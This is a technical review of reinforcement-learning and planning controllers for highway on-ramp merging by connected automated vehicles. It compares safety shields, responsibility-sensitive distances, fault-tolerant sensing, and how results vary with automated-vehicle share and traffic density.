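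The researchers trained PPO, DQN and DDQN for a million decisions each. DQN estimates the value of every action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and DDQN is a version that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate. With the risk penalty, PPO succeeded in more than 97.5 percent of attempts and collided in less than 1 percent at every traffic level, but it took about 10 percent more decisions per join than the other two. DQN and DDQN fell below 90 percent success when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour, mostly because they joined in the wrong place or never finished. Without the penalty they failed less often, but most collision rates rose.

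For those four busiest cases, Yin and colleagues removed the penalty and added the shield, which blocks any action that violates the TTC limits. The table gives the success rate, with the share of abandoned attempts in brackets:

| Vehicles per hour in the outer lane | DQN | DDQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.7% (6.1%) | 97.1% (2.8%) | 94.4% (5.2%) |
| 1,000 | 93.3% (6.5%) | 96.3% (3.4%) | 96.1% (3.5%) |
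| 1,500 | 92.8% (7.0%) | 96.3% (3.6%) | 96.9% (2.8%) |
| 2,000 | 91.6% (8.3%) | 95.5% (4.3%) | 96.8% (2.8%) |

Collisions fell to zero after rounding, except for PPO in the heaviest traffic, where the rate was 0.1 percent. The paper's conclusion describes the shielded DQN and DDQN results as guaranteed free of collisions, but tests cannot guarantee this. The shield would also let a CAV pull in 3 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at the same speed, because TTC is then undefined.

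For DQN and DDQN, the shield gave better collision and success rates. For PPO, it eliminated a collision rate of under 1 percent but slightly lowered the success rate, which is worthwhile when the CAV can try again later. The study did not test the penalty and the shield together, but a policy that had already learned to avoid low TTCs would probably trigger the shield less and abandon fewer joins.

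### Learning the order and calculating the trajectories

A planner can also handle most of the driving and leave only one decision to the learned policy. At a merge, the hard decision is the order in which vehicles go. If each stream keeps its own order, 10 ramp vehicles and 10 mainline vehicles can merge in 184,756 sequences. Once the sequence is fixed, calculating each vehicle's speed is much easier.

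*Optimizing on-ramp merging for connected and automated vehicles* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, splits the work between a learned controller and an optimal controller. The learned controller sets the merging order through virtual traffic signals, which exist only as messages to the CAVs and show either Yield or Green. The optimal controller then calculates speed profiles that keep the vehicles apart. For example, a ramp CAV travelling at 20 m/s, 200 metres from the merging point, would reach it in 10 seconds, at the same moment as a mainline CAV. If the ramp CAV has to yield and arrive 1.5 seconds later, its average speed must drop to 17.4 m/s. The optimal controller determines how to spread that slowdown over the 200 metres.

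A planner has to finish its calculation while the vehicles are moving. In *Pseudospectral convex optimization for on-ramp merging control of connected vehicles*, Shi, Wang and colleagues say that nonlinear vehicle dynamics, an awkward fuel model and uncertain interactions between vehicles make this hard. Pseudospectral methods describe a whole speed profile by its values at a few well-chosen points. Convex optimisation recasts the problem so that a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum.

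Compared with baseline methods, the Oak Ridge controller raised mainline throughput by 12.5 percent and cut fuel use by 31.7 percent. Emergency braking fell by only 28 percent, even though the planned trajectories were free of collisions. The design is for CAVs, and its developers leave mixed traffic on several lanes to future work. *Learning-based Lane Selection and Driving Orders for Connected Automated Vehicles*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, extends the same division of labour to multi-lane highways, where the controller chooses each vehicle's lane as well as the driving order.

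### Wrong, late and missing data

Filters and planners need data on where the other vehicles are. Shi and colleagues, whose fault-tolerant merging controller was described earlier, studied what happens when those data are wrong. Their simulation has four CAVs, no human drivers, one mainline lane and one ramp. One vehicle randomly receives a false position and speed for one of its neighbours.

Random errors are often harmless, so the researchers trained a second network as an adversary. It receives all the vehicles' observations and learns which errors, within set bounds, reduce the group's reward most. If a neighbour is made to appear further ahead and faster than it is, the CAV may drive into it. If the neighbour is made to appear further back and slower, the CAV brakes unnecessarily and the vehicles behind brake too.

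The CAVs defend against faults with a network that has memory. Real vehicles move smoothly, so a neighbour that seems to jump 6 metres forward in one step is suspect. For each neighbour, the network estimates the probability of a fault and the true position and speed, and the driving policy receives these estimates along with the raw data. The network detected 95.8 percent of the faults and raised 37 false alarms in nearly 60,000 normal observations. It reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres and the speed error from 3.5 to 1.5 m/s. Slow drift was harder to detect. When an error grew by a metre per step, the network detected it only after it had reached 4 metres.

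Shi and colleagues trained each method six times and tested the best policy of each:

| Errors in the test | Fault-tolerant: collisions | Fault-tolerant: time steps to finish | Standard learner: collisions | Standard learner: time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 17.67 | 13.1% | 17.47 |
| Random | 10.4% | 17.73 | 19.6% | 17.49 |
| From an adversary retrained against that policy | 10.1% | 17.97 | 21.6% | 18.36 |

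The study measures efficiency by completion time instead of speed. For the fault-tolerant policy, errors increased that time by at most 1.7 percent but made collisions about four times as common. The paper describes performance as close to the fault-free level. This holds for the average over all six trained policies, which crashed in 12.5 percent of runs with adversarial errors, compared with 11.3 percent for a standard learner that never encountered errors. Both rates are very high, partly because the researchers made the task difficult with short headways and widely varying starting speeds.

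The errors that remain after correction would also be too large for a precise safety filter. They average 3.4 metres, while Xu and colleagues' filter keeps vehicles at least 10 centimetres apart.

There is much less evidence on late or missing messages. Xu and colleagues assume every message arrives reliably and without delay, and Yin and colleagues assume data arrive in time. Shi and colleagues intend their false values to cover communication faults, but in their simulation a neighbour never goes missing from the data. Their controller represents an absent neighbour as a row of zeros, so if a lost message produced the same zeros, the CAV would treat an occupied space as empty.

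Suppose a mainline vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s² and its messages reach a CAV half a second late. If the CAV assumes the vehicle's speed is constant, it will place the vehicle 0.75 metres too far forward and overestimate its speed by 3 m/s. In the RSS example, adding that half second to the response time raises the safe distance from 45 to 65 metres.

Losing an occasional message matters less if messages are frequent. At ten messages a second, if each has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, a half-second silence on one link would occur about once every three hours. Real losses often come in bursts, for instance when a truck blocks the signal, so long silences would be more common than this estimate.

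### Human drivers outside the assumed limits

Each safeguard fails when a driver does something its assumptions exclude:

| Safeguard | What it promises | What it assumes | How a human driver can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | Average cost below a limit | Traffic like the training traffic | By doing anything rare in training |
| Li and colleagues' shield | No predicted conflict within its short horizon | Neighbours hold their speed | By speeding up to close the gap |
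| Barrier looking ahead to a stop | No collision at any time step | Every vehicle cooperates and can brake at once | By reacting late |
| RSS | The CAV does not cause a crash | Others brake no harder than B | By braking harder, or cutting in very close |
| Learned order with planned trajectories | Planned paths that never conflict | Every vehicle follows the order | By ignoring a signal that only CAVs receive |

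RSS gives less protection if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed, but this does not always cause a crash. If that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the safe distance in the example should have been 58 metres, so the CAV is 13 metres too close. It can still avoid a crash by braking harder than the 4 m/s² in the formula. It needs about 4.4 m/s² if it held its speed during its response time, and about 4.7 m/s² if it accelerated. A CAV that held its speed for half a second and then also braked at 8 m/s² would need a distance of only 12.5 metres.

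A close cut-in leaves less room for recovery. Suppose a driver doing 20 m/s pulls in 10 metres ahead of a CAV doing 25 m/s and immediately brakes at 6 m/s². The driver stops after 33 metres, so the CAV has 43 metres. With a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 52 metres to stop. A filter on the CAV's actions can prevent this crash only if the CAV has already slowed down in anticipation. Under RSS the driver would be responsible, but the passengers could still be hurt.

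The filter that predicts motion until the vehicles stop depends most on cooperation. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the predicted gap never shrinks, so the filter can approve a gap just over 10 centimetres. A human follower who reacts one second late at 25 m/s would need a gap of 25 metres.

Xu and colleagues' comparison with human drivers does not test this. They replaced each of 1,264 vehicles recorded at a German roundabout with a controlled vehicle. None crashed, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, though jerk was almost four times as high. The time saving came mainly from accepting smaller gaps. The controlled vehicles were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle if it was more than 1.4 seconds away, whereas the threshold for human drivers was 3.9 seconds. The filter ignores right of way, and in one case a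 circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in. A CAV can brake on cue, but a human driver who expected priority might not.

### Stranded at the end of the ramp

A safety layer could allow for such drivers by assuming later reactions and harder braking, but this extra caution is also dangerous at a ramp. With the RSS values above, a merging CAV needs 45 metres ahead and 45 behind, which with its own length makes a gap of about 95 metres. In a lane carrying 2,000 vehicles an hour at 25 m/s, the average gap is about 40 metres. A CAV that requires the full distance will reject almost every gap until its own lane ends.

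Slowing down to wait for a better gap makes the next merge harder. If the CAV can accelerate at 2.6 m/s² and the mainline car behind holds 25 m/s, that car gains on it until their speeds match:

| CAV's speed when it merges | Distance the car behind gains |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m |
| 15 m/s | 19 m |
| 10 m/s | 43 m |
| 0 | 120 m |

Li and colleagues' shield slows the CAV when it predicts a collision or finds the lane blocked, and never speeds it up to reach a gap ahead. At 20 m/s, their 70-metre merge lane allows only seven decisions. The penalty for failing to merge encourages the policy to prepare earlier, but the shield does not consider how much lane is left. Xu and colleagues' filter always treats a standstill as safe, although it is the outcome a controller most needs to avoid on a merge lane.

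Tests also show the effects of overcaution. When Xu and colleagues set α to 0.1 instead of 0.5, 15 percent fewer vehicles reached their exits, and safety did not improve because neither setting produced a collision. In Yin and colleagues' study, vehicles abandoned 2.8 to 8.3 percent of joins because of the shield. If the same rates applied to a ramp carrying 500 vehicles an hour, 14 to 42 of them would fail to merge, and each one that stopped would block the vehicles behind it.

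A CAV on the mainline can reduce the problem by opening the gap that the merging vehicle needs. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) uses control barrier functions, without learning, to let vehicles negotiate these gaps with no fixed order or priority. Each vehicle predicts what the others will do and corrects its plan when they disagree. In simulations, traffic flowed better and used less energy than when vehicles merged in order of arrival, and it never became gridlocked. All the simulated vehicles were CAVs, so the simulations did not test how the method handles a mainline driver who refuses to make room.

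## How results change with the share of automated vehicles

Deshpande and Jankovic's vehicles can negotiate gaps because they are all CAVs. In randomly mixed traffic, most merges would involve at least one human driver until CAVs made up about 71 percent of vehicles. Controllers that rely on negotiation therefore need many CAVs, while others have improved simulated traffic when CAVs made up 10 percent of vehicles or less.

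### How often CAVs meet

Let p be the penetration rate, and suppose the two kinds of vehicle mix at random. A negotiated merge needs a CAV on the ramp and another on the mainline, and the chance of that is p². A controller that smooths traffic upstream of the ramp needs only one CAV somewhere in a line of vehicles. For a line of ten, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Penetration rate | Both merging vehicles are CAVs | At least one CAV in ten vehicles | Average number of human-driven vehicles between CAVs |
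|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 10% | 99 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 40% | 19 |
| 10% | 1% | 65% | 9 |
| 20% | 4% | 89% | 4 |
| 30% | 9% | 97% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 36% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |

When 10 percent of vehicles are CAVs, vehicles can negotiate only one merge in a hundred, because both must be CAVs. Opening a gap for a ramp vehicle requires only the mainline vehicle behind the gap to be a CAV, so the chance equals the CAV share, 10 percent. Nearly two thirds of ten-vehicle groups contain at least one CAV, and in a single lane, one CAV sets the pace for every vehicle behind it because none can overtake.

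*Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier rule-based method for coordinated merging that creates gaps between mainline vehicles but has little effect unless the share of CAVs is high. *Assessing the Implications of Automated Merging Control* (2021) simulated centrally coordinated merging and found the largest fuel savings in moderate congestion with more than 40 percent CAVs. When 40 percent of vehicles are CAVs, both vehicles involved are CAVs in 16 percent of merges.

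Smoothing traffic is harder with a second lane, because drivers can pass a slow CAV unless another is beside it. When 10 percent of vehicles are CAVs, a group of ten vehicles has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one, so the chance that groups in both lanes do is 0.65², or 42 percent.

### Smoothing traffic with one CAV in ten

When a ramp vehicle merges into a small gap, the driver behind brakes, the next driver brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels upstream as a stop-and-go wave. Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen, in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained CAVs to absorb such waves. On a simulated highway, the waves were much rarer and weaker with 2.5 percent CAVs and almost disappeared with 10 percent. The CAVs slow down early when a wave forms near the ramp, so the vehicles behind them arrive after it has begun to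 clear.

Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, turned a similar merge into a standard test. They built it in Flow, software that connects SUMO to reinforcement-learning programs. Every hour, 2,000 vehicles arrive on a single mainline lane and 100 on the ramp. Without CAVs, the average speed is 7.4 m/s. With CAVs, Vinitsky and colleagues report these speeds for four training methods:

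| Training method | 10% CAVs | 25% CAVs | 33% CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, a forerunner of PPO | 15.0 m/s | 13.7 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| PPO | 13.7 m/s | 14.6 m/s | 14.5 m/s |
| Evolution strategies | 13.3 m/s | 17.3 m/s | 17.3 m/s |
| Augmented random search | 11.3 m/s | 11.1 m/s | 11.5 m/s |

Evolution strategies and random search make random changes to the policy and move towards those that score well. With TRPO, raising the share of CAVs from zero to 10 percent doubled the average speed. Going from 10 to 33 percent added 4 m/s with evolution strategies and less than 1 m/s with PPO or random search, while TRPO's result got slightly worse. A single controller chose the acceleration of every CAV, up to 5 of them at 10 percent and 17 at 33 percent, so adding CAVs also made the learning problem larger.

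Average speed can mislead here too, as Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, demonstrated. They used nearly the same merge, with 10 percent CAVs on the mainline and 200 vehicles an hour on the ramp, and trained a central controller with three different rewards:

| Reward | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour | Average speed |
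|---|---|---|---|
| No CAVs | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 m/s |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 m/s |
| Speed, with a penalty for short headways | 1,769 | 1,725 | 19.0 m/s |
| Vehicles leaving | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 m/s |

The controller trained to maximize average speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11 percent fewer vehicles got through than with human drivers alone. A CAV can raise the average speed by holding traffic back at the start of the road, because the average leaves out vehicles that haven't entered. Rewarding the controller for each vehicle that left the road increased outflow by 16 percent. Even then, only 1,865 of the 2,200 vehicles due each hour got onto the road.

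CAVs that relied on their own sensors, with no central controller, did almost as well. At best, 1,797 vehicles an hour left the road.

Gains were much smaller on a longer road. Cui and colleagues also modelled part of Interstate 696 in Michigan, simplified to one lane and just over 8 kilometres long. With 10 percent CAVs, their best controller raised outflow by 9 percent and average speed by 5 percent, from 16.3 to 17.1 m/s. That saves a driver roughly 23 seconds over the whole distance. Speed had more than doubled on the 700-metre road, where the merge affected nearly the whole length.

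In *Using autonomous vehicles to improve traffic conditions*, Carvalho tested 10 percent CAVs on mainlines with one and two lanes. On one lane, the average speed doubled and outflow rose by 8 percent. On two lanes, with 3,500 vehicles an hour on the mainline and 200 on the ramp, speed rose from 10.2 to 13.1 m/s and outflow rose by 5 percent, from 2,902 to 3,045 vehicles an hour.

With two lanes, the CAVs stayed mostly in the left lane, although Carvalho had expected them to gather in the right lane, next to the ramp. Human drivers in the right lane were moving left to avoid the merge, which caused a second, much larger merge in the left lane. When a wave formed, the CAVs switched rapidly between lanes and forced the drivers around them to brake. Such weaving could cause crashes on a real highway, but Carvalho measured speed and outflow, not safety.

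### Learning from recorded data

*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) reports that the benefits of adding CAVs level off when they make up about 30 to 35 percent of vehicles. The controller learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, because trial and error on a real road would be dangerous. Since the policy can't try out actions as it learns, it may come to favour ones that look good only because the records contain few examples of them.

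Each CAV observes only the traffic near it, so the first step is to reconstruct the rest. A network takes every CAV's ten most recent observations and actions and estimates the density and average speed on each 300-metre stretch of road. Training penalises estimates that conflict with a traffic-flow model, whose central rule is that vehicles can't appear from nowhere or vanish:

new density = old density + (time step / length of stretch) × (flow in − flow out)

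where traffic from the ramp counts as flow in. Seven more networks then learn to predict how the traffic will change and what reward will follow. The policy trains with MAPPO on imagined traffic, which starts from a recorded situation and runs up to five steps ahead. Where the records are thin, the seven networks tend to disagree, and the policy receives a lower reward:

training reward = predicted reward − 0.5 × disagreement

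If the disagreement passes a set limit, the imagined run stops.

The recorded data also come from a simulator, SUMO, which Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 times with CAVs that followed preset rules with varying amounts of randomness. The runs produced about a million steps. The simulated road represents a section of the Hujin expressway in China, with a demand of 2,500 vehicles an hour on the mainline and 1,800 on the ramp. The ramp supplies 42 percent of the traffic, which makes this merge unusually demanding.

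These are the results with 15 percent CAVs:

| Controller | Average travel time | Average time lost to congestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145.8 s | 85.4 s |
| Offline, complete method | 117.0 s | 54.6 s |
| Offline, without the traffic-flow model | 122.9 s | 65.4 s |
| Offline, without imagined traffic | 120.7 s | 57.1 s |
| Ordinary MAPPO, trained by trial and error | 107.9 s | 47.5 s |

Offline learning reduced travel time by about three quarters as much as learning by trial and error did. The traffic-flow model saved about 6 seconds and the imagined traffic about 4, though the version without imagined traffic also used a different learning algorithm. Average waiting time fell by 62 percent, but only from 0.99 to 0.38 seconds.

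Adding CAVs reduced travel time most when their share was low. The arithmetic above suggests that the benefit levels off because most groups of vehicles soon contain a CAV. These CAVs control only their acceleration, so they help by regulating the vehicles behind them. When 30 percent of vehicles are CAVs, 97 percent of ten-vehicle groups already contain one, and additional CAVs mostly join those groups. The choice of ten vehicles is arbitrary, but for groups of five the figure is still 83 percent.

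### Z-Merge from 5 to 60 percent

Ibork and colleagues tested Z-Merge over a wider range of penetration rates. Its CAVs also change lanes and open gaps for particular vehicles, so adding more CAVs should keep helping up to a higher penetration rate.

The roadside unit divides the road into three zones: the 150 metres of mainline before the merge, the 100-metre merging zone and the 100-metre ramp. Each connected automated vehicle makes a decision every tenth of a second using 42 numbers: the unit's summaries of these zones and data on the vehicle itself and its neighbours.

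The design assumes that every vehicle reports to the roadside unit, so human-driven vehicles would need radios too. If only CAVs reported and they made up 5 percent of traffic, the roadside unit would receive no data from a zone with ten vehicles 60 percent of the time.

A CAV has five options: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, set an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², set a following gap between 5 and 20 metres, or make no change. An ordinary Q-network can rank a short list of actions, but not every possible acceleration, so Z-Merge uses two networks. The first proposes the best acceleration and the best gap, and the second scores the five options using those values. If the first network proposes 0.8 m/s² and 14 metres, the second might give the acceleration a score of 2.4, the gap 3.6 and a lane change to the left 3.1. The CAV would then set a 14-metre gap, because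 that option has the highest score. On a desktop computer, a decision took 12 milliseconds on average.

The reward has six parts, for efficiency, safety, comfort, queues, lane changes and vehicles stuck at the end of the ramp. The tanh function squeezes each part into the range from −1 to 1 so that none dominates. A collision, a lane change and a single step with ten vehicles queuing all start at −1 and become −0.76, so they carry the same penalty before weighting. Only the weights, which Ibork and colleagues chose by trial, can make a collision count for more.

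The table compares Z-Merge with the rival that only opens gaps. Collision rates are per CAV, and success rates are per ramp vehicle:

| CAVs | Z-Merge: speed | Z-Merge: collisions | Z-Merge: success | Gap-only: speed | Gap-only: collisions | Gap-only: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.65 m/s | 6.27% | 16.46% | 9.56 m/s | 0% | 16.42% |
| 10% | 12.31 m/s | 5.31% | 25.31% | 9.43 m/s | 0.07% | 20.92% |
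| 20% | 16.38 m/s | 4.99% | 51.15% | 9.41 m/s | 0.10% | 28.16% |
| 40% | 21.58 m/s | 4.26% | 85.23% | 9.34 m/s | 0.02% | 45.47% |
| 60% | 23.28 m/s | 2.66% | 93.25% | 9.12 m/s | 0.07% | 59.36% |

Speed under Z-Merge more than doubled as the CAV share rose from 5 to 60 percent, with most of the gain coming before 40 percent. The gap-only controller had almost no collisions, but traffic stayed near 9 m/s at every CAV share. Its queues grew as CAVs became more common, because more CAVs open more gaps and each gap slows the vehicles behind it. The low speed, as well as the absence of lane changes, may help explain why it had so few collisions.

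Z-Merge's falling collision rate is only partly reassuring because it counts only CAVs, and their number rises. Among 100 vehicles at a penetration rate of 5 percent, 0.3 of the 5 CAVs collide on average. At 60 percent, 1.6 of the 60 CAVs collide, which is about five times as many, although each CAV is less likely to crash. Neither figure includes crashes that involve only human-driven vehicles.

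Among the controllers that change lanes, one that relies on lane changes alone had a lower collision rate than Z-Merge at 40 percent CAVs (3.52 percent) and at 60 percent CAVs (2.14 percent), although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

As mentioned earlier, the paper's text and table conflict on the collision rate of the rival method that combines gaps and lane changes using information from the merging zone alone. In the text, the rate falls from 21.20 percent at the lowest penetration rate to 4.53 percent at the highest. In the table, it barely changes, from 6.32 to 6.21 percent. The table is probably right, because it matches the text's other figure of up to 57.16 percent fewer collisions with Z-Merge than with this rival. There is therefore no good evidence that the rival became safer as CAVs became more common.

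The traffic demand is also implausible. Ibork and colleagues set it at 3,600 vehicles per hour per lane on the mainline, or one vehicle a second. Real lanes carry around 2,000, and 2,300 at most. If the simulated lanes could not carry 3,600 either, the excess vehicles waited outside the road, and the average speed doesn't include them. The number would make more sense as the total for two lanes.

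Ibork and colleagues report no result for traffic without CAVs, so we can't tell whether a penetration rate of 5 percent is better than none. Their standard setup has 60 percent CAVs. If they trained the policy only in that setup, part of its weakness at low rates could come from unfamiliar traffic rather than a shortage of CAVs.

### When more CAVs make traffic worse

Long following distances behind human drivers can outweigh the benefit of CAVs that follow one another closely. Suppose human drivers pass a point every 1.8 seconds, which gives a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour. A CAV follows 2.5 seconds behind a human-driven vehicle, but only 1.2 seconds behind another CAV. With random mixing, the average time between vehicles is

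1.8(1 − p) + 2.5p(1 − p) + 1.2p²

| Penetration rate | Capacity of the lane |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 vehicles per hour |
| 10% | 1,939 |
| 30% | 1,902 |
| 60% | 2,055 |
| 100% | 3,000 |

As the share of CAVs rises, capacity falls at first because most CAVs are following human drivers, and it doesn't return to its original level until the share reaches 54 percent. If CAVs kept shorter following times behind human drivers, the drop would shrink or disappear. The values are only illustrative, but they show that a gain with 100 percent CAVs does not imply a gain with 20 percent.

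Adaptive cruise control can also amplify waves. If, for example, each human driver responds to a dip in speed with a dip 5 percent larger, a dip of 1 m/s grows to 4.3 m/s after 30 vehicles. If 3 of the 30 are CAVs that each shrink the dip by 30 percent, it reaches only 1.3 m/s. If those three instead have a badly tuned cruise control that enlarges the dip by 20 percent, it reaches 6.5 m/s. A few vehicles can therefore greatly weaken or strengthen a wave, depending on how they respond to the vehicle ahead.

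Close following brings a similar risk. Qin, Xie and colleagues simulated platoons on a straight single-lane road without ramps in *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026). When they let vehicles without radios join freely, the platoons grew quickly and became more likely to pass on disturbances. They also cite earlier research in which platoons raised a road's capacity up to a critical platoon size, beyond which capacity could fall. Long platoons would probably cause further trouble at a ramp because they leave few gaps for merging vehicles.

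More CAVs can also be harder to train. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021) found the highest throughput at a simulated intersection with 33 percent CAVs. Throughput was lower at 50 and 100 percent, even though each policy was trained at the penetration rate where it was tested. The paper attributes the result at 100 percent to the need to coordinate about 30 vehicles at once. At another simulated intersection, *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found the lowest delay with 20 percent CAVs, and safety violations rose again at 100 percent. The results varied widely between runs, so the exact optimum is unreliable. CAVs could simply imitate human drivers, so a well-trained controller should never do worse with more CAVs, and these declines therefore reflect the limits of training.

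A badly chosen reward harmed traffic more than any change in penetration rate did. Carvalho's reward combined two goals, clearing waves and moving CAVs into the right lane. Of the five weightings tried, only equal weights produced the improvement described earlier. The other four left traffic slower than it was without CAVs, and the worst cut outflow by a third, to 1,955 vehicles an hour.

Cui and colleagues got an even worse result when they rewarded each CAV only for the average speed of all vehicles. The CAVs learned to stop on the mainline so that ramp vehicles could drive past at full speed. Only 271 vehicles an hour got through, compared with 1,558 without CAVs. Adding a bonus for leaving the road solved this problem.

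### Training at one penetration rate and driving at another

The share of CAVs on a real highway would vary from hour to hour, and a policy can't be retrained each time it changes. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) looked for a single policy that would work despite these changes. They trained 30 policies for a one-lane merge, each with a different combination of penetration rate (10, 30, 50, 80 or 100 percent), mainline demand, and random or even spacing of the CAVs. They tested the policies with up to 40 percent CAVs and ran each test 100 times.

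The most reliable policy was trained in traffic with 30 percent CAVs, random spacing and the highest demand, 2,000 vehicles an hour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy trained at 10 percent rarely encounters CAVs close together, while one trained at 80 percent rarely encounters them far apart. Random spacing produces both situations. With random spacing at 10 percent, about one in eight stretches of 20 vehicles has no CAV, which never happens with even spacing. Policies trained with random spacing also did better in tests with even spacing.

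The chosen policy improved on human-driven traffic at every penetration rate from 1 percent up. At 1 percent and 2,000 vehicles an hour, a CAV arrives only once every three minutes on average. The improvement was statistically significant, though with 100 runs per test, even a small effect can reach significance.

It also worked on roads it had not trained on. With two ramps, it helped most when the ramps were far apart. The benefit was small when they were 200 metres apart, because a CAV approaching the first ramp could not detect congestion at the second. On a two-lane mainline with CAVs only in the right lane, average speed roughly doubled and outflow rose by about 4 percent. This looks better than Carvalho's result, but the left lane carried only 1,600 vehicles an hour, and the CAVs were already in the lane next to the ramp.

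### Who gains

In a single lane, everyone behind a CAV benefits when it prevents a wave. If 10 percent of vehicles are CAVs and each vehicle saves the same amount of time, people in human-driven vehicles receive 90 percent of the total saving, even though the CAV owners pay for the equipment.

However, a CAV's owner doesn't necessarily have to make a sacrifice. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, each CAV was penalized for every moment it spent on the road and got no reward for helping others. Outflow still rose by 12 percent. Adding a small reward for everyone's speed and a bonus for leaving the road raised the gain to 15 percent. On this road, avoiding stop-and-go traffic was in the CAV's own interest. With several lanes, the CAV's interests diverge from those of other traffic, because human drivers can pass a CAV that slows down and fill the space it leaves.

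Negotiated merging favours CAV users more directly. When 20 percent of vehicles are CAVs, a CAV on the ramp has a one-in-five chance of meeting a mainline vehicle that can negotiate. A human driver on the ramp can't negotiate and depends on a CAV to make room.

In Ibork and colleagues' results, human drivers also clearly merged more successfully at the higher share of CAVs, provided the ramp had the same mix of vehicles as the mainline. The published averages combine CAVs with human-driven vehicles, so they give only limits on the human drivers' success rate. With 5 percent CAVs, 16.46 percent of ramp vehicles merged successfully. Even if none of those were CAVs, at most 17 percent of the human drivers on the ramp succeeded. With 60 percent CAVs, the overall rate was 93.25 percent, so even if every CAV merged, at least 83 percent of the human drivers did too. The averages don't establish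 a similar gain under the gap-only controller, because 59 percent of ramp vehicles merged with 60 percent CAVs, and all of them could have been CAVs.

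## How results change with traffic density

A merging controller makes little difference on a quiet road, where ramp vehicles find gaps without help. It should help most when demand is close to capacity, because a small improvement can then prevent a queue and the capacity drop that follows. When demand is far above capacity, a queue forms with or without the controller.

Suppose human drivers can get 2,000 vehicles an hour through a merge, a controller raises this to 2,100, and a queue reduces either figure by 10 percent:

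| Demand per hour | Queue growth without the controller | Queue growth with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | None | None |
| 2,080 | 280 vehicles per hour | None |
| 2,600 | 800 vehicles per hour | 710 vehicles per hour |

The same controller prevents the queue at a demand of 2,080 but slows its growth by only 11 percent at 2,600. Crawling traffic also has no spare gaps. A mainline CAV can still let a ramp vehicle in, but the vehicles behind it wait longer, so yielding mostly changes the order in which vehicles pass.

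### What "density" means in these studies

Merging studies are hard to check against this pattern because they use "density" to mean different things. In some, it is the number of vehicles placed on a short road at the start of a run. Chen and colleagues' hard setting has 7 to 11 vehicles on the first 220 metres of the mainline and of the ramp, or one every 40 to 63 metres of lane. That spacing is about the same as in a lane near capacity, but the road behind these vehicles is empty.

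Other studies give demand in vehicles per hour. Pan and colleagues label 300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour as low, medium and high density. At 900, 80 percent of the vehicles use the two-lane mainline, so each lane carries 360 an hour, or one every 10 seconds. At 30 m/s they are 300 metres apart, so the "high" density is about 3 vehicles per kilometre of lane, which is light traffic. The implausible mainline demand that Ibork and colleagues set is ten times as high per lane.

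A few studies set the spacing between vehicles, which determines the density. Lubars and colleagues simulated mainline traffic at 7, 11 and 15 m/s with an average of 1.6 seconds between vehicles. The flow is 2,250 vehicles an hour in all three cases, but the density falls from 89 to 57 to 42 vehicles per kilometre as speed rises. These conditions look the same in a study that reports only hourly demand, although a ramp driver would find the slowest traffic much harder to enter.

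Pan and colleagues' controllers performed similarly at low demand and differed more as demand rose, which matches the first part of the expected pattern. But their simulated road jams too easily, so the differences probably appeared at a lower demand than they would on a real highway.

### DIACC, a controller for lane closures

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested DIACC (Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control), released in March 2026, with different numbers of vehicles and at bottlenecks where the road loses a quarter or half of its lanes, rather than at on-ramps. Vehicles in a closing lane are already moving with the traffic and can change lanes early, whereas a ramp vehicle has to gain speed and find a gap within a short acceleration lane.

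DIACC extends MAPPO. Each CAV can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, decelerate or continue unchanged. It observes its own motion, the six closest vehicles and the road layout. It also uses shared data on the vehicle count, density, average speed and share of CAVs in its own and neighbouring lanes.

A CAV uses one attention network for neighbouring CAVs and another for neighbouring human-driven vehicles. Each network scores how relevant each neighbour is and converts the scores into weights with the softmax formula. If three human-driven vehicles score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the first has the most influence on the CAV's decision. Both networks use the vehicles' recent movements. The one for CAVs also uses each neighbour's previous decision, which human drivers can't transmit.

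During training, the critic receives the state of the whole road. It links each vehicle to its neighbours and learns how interactions between them affect the speed and density of every lane. This should help it identify when a local action, such as yielding, improves traffic elsewhere.

The reward gives extra weight to the CAVs that are doing worst:

weight of a CAV = exp(−its reward / τ) / sum of exp(−reward / τ) over all CAVs

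The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the reward favours them. For three CAVs, the weights could be:

| CAV's own reward | Weight when τ = 2 | Weight when τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| −0.5 | 32% | Under 0.1% |
| −1.0 | 41% | Over 99.9% |

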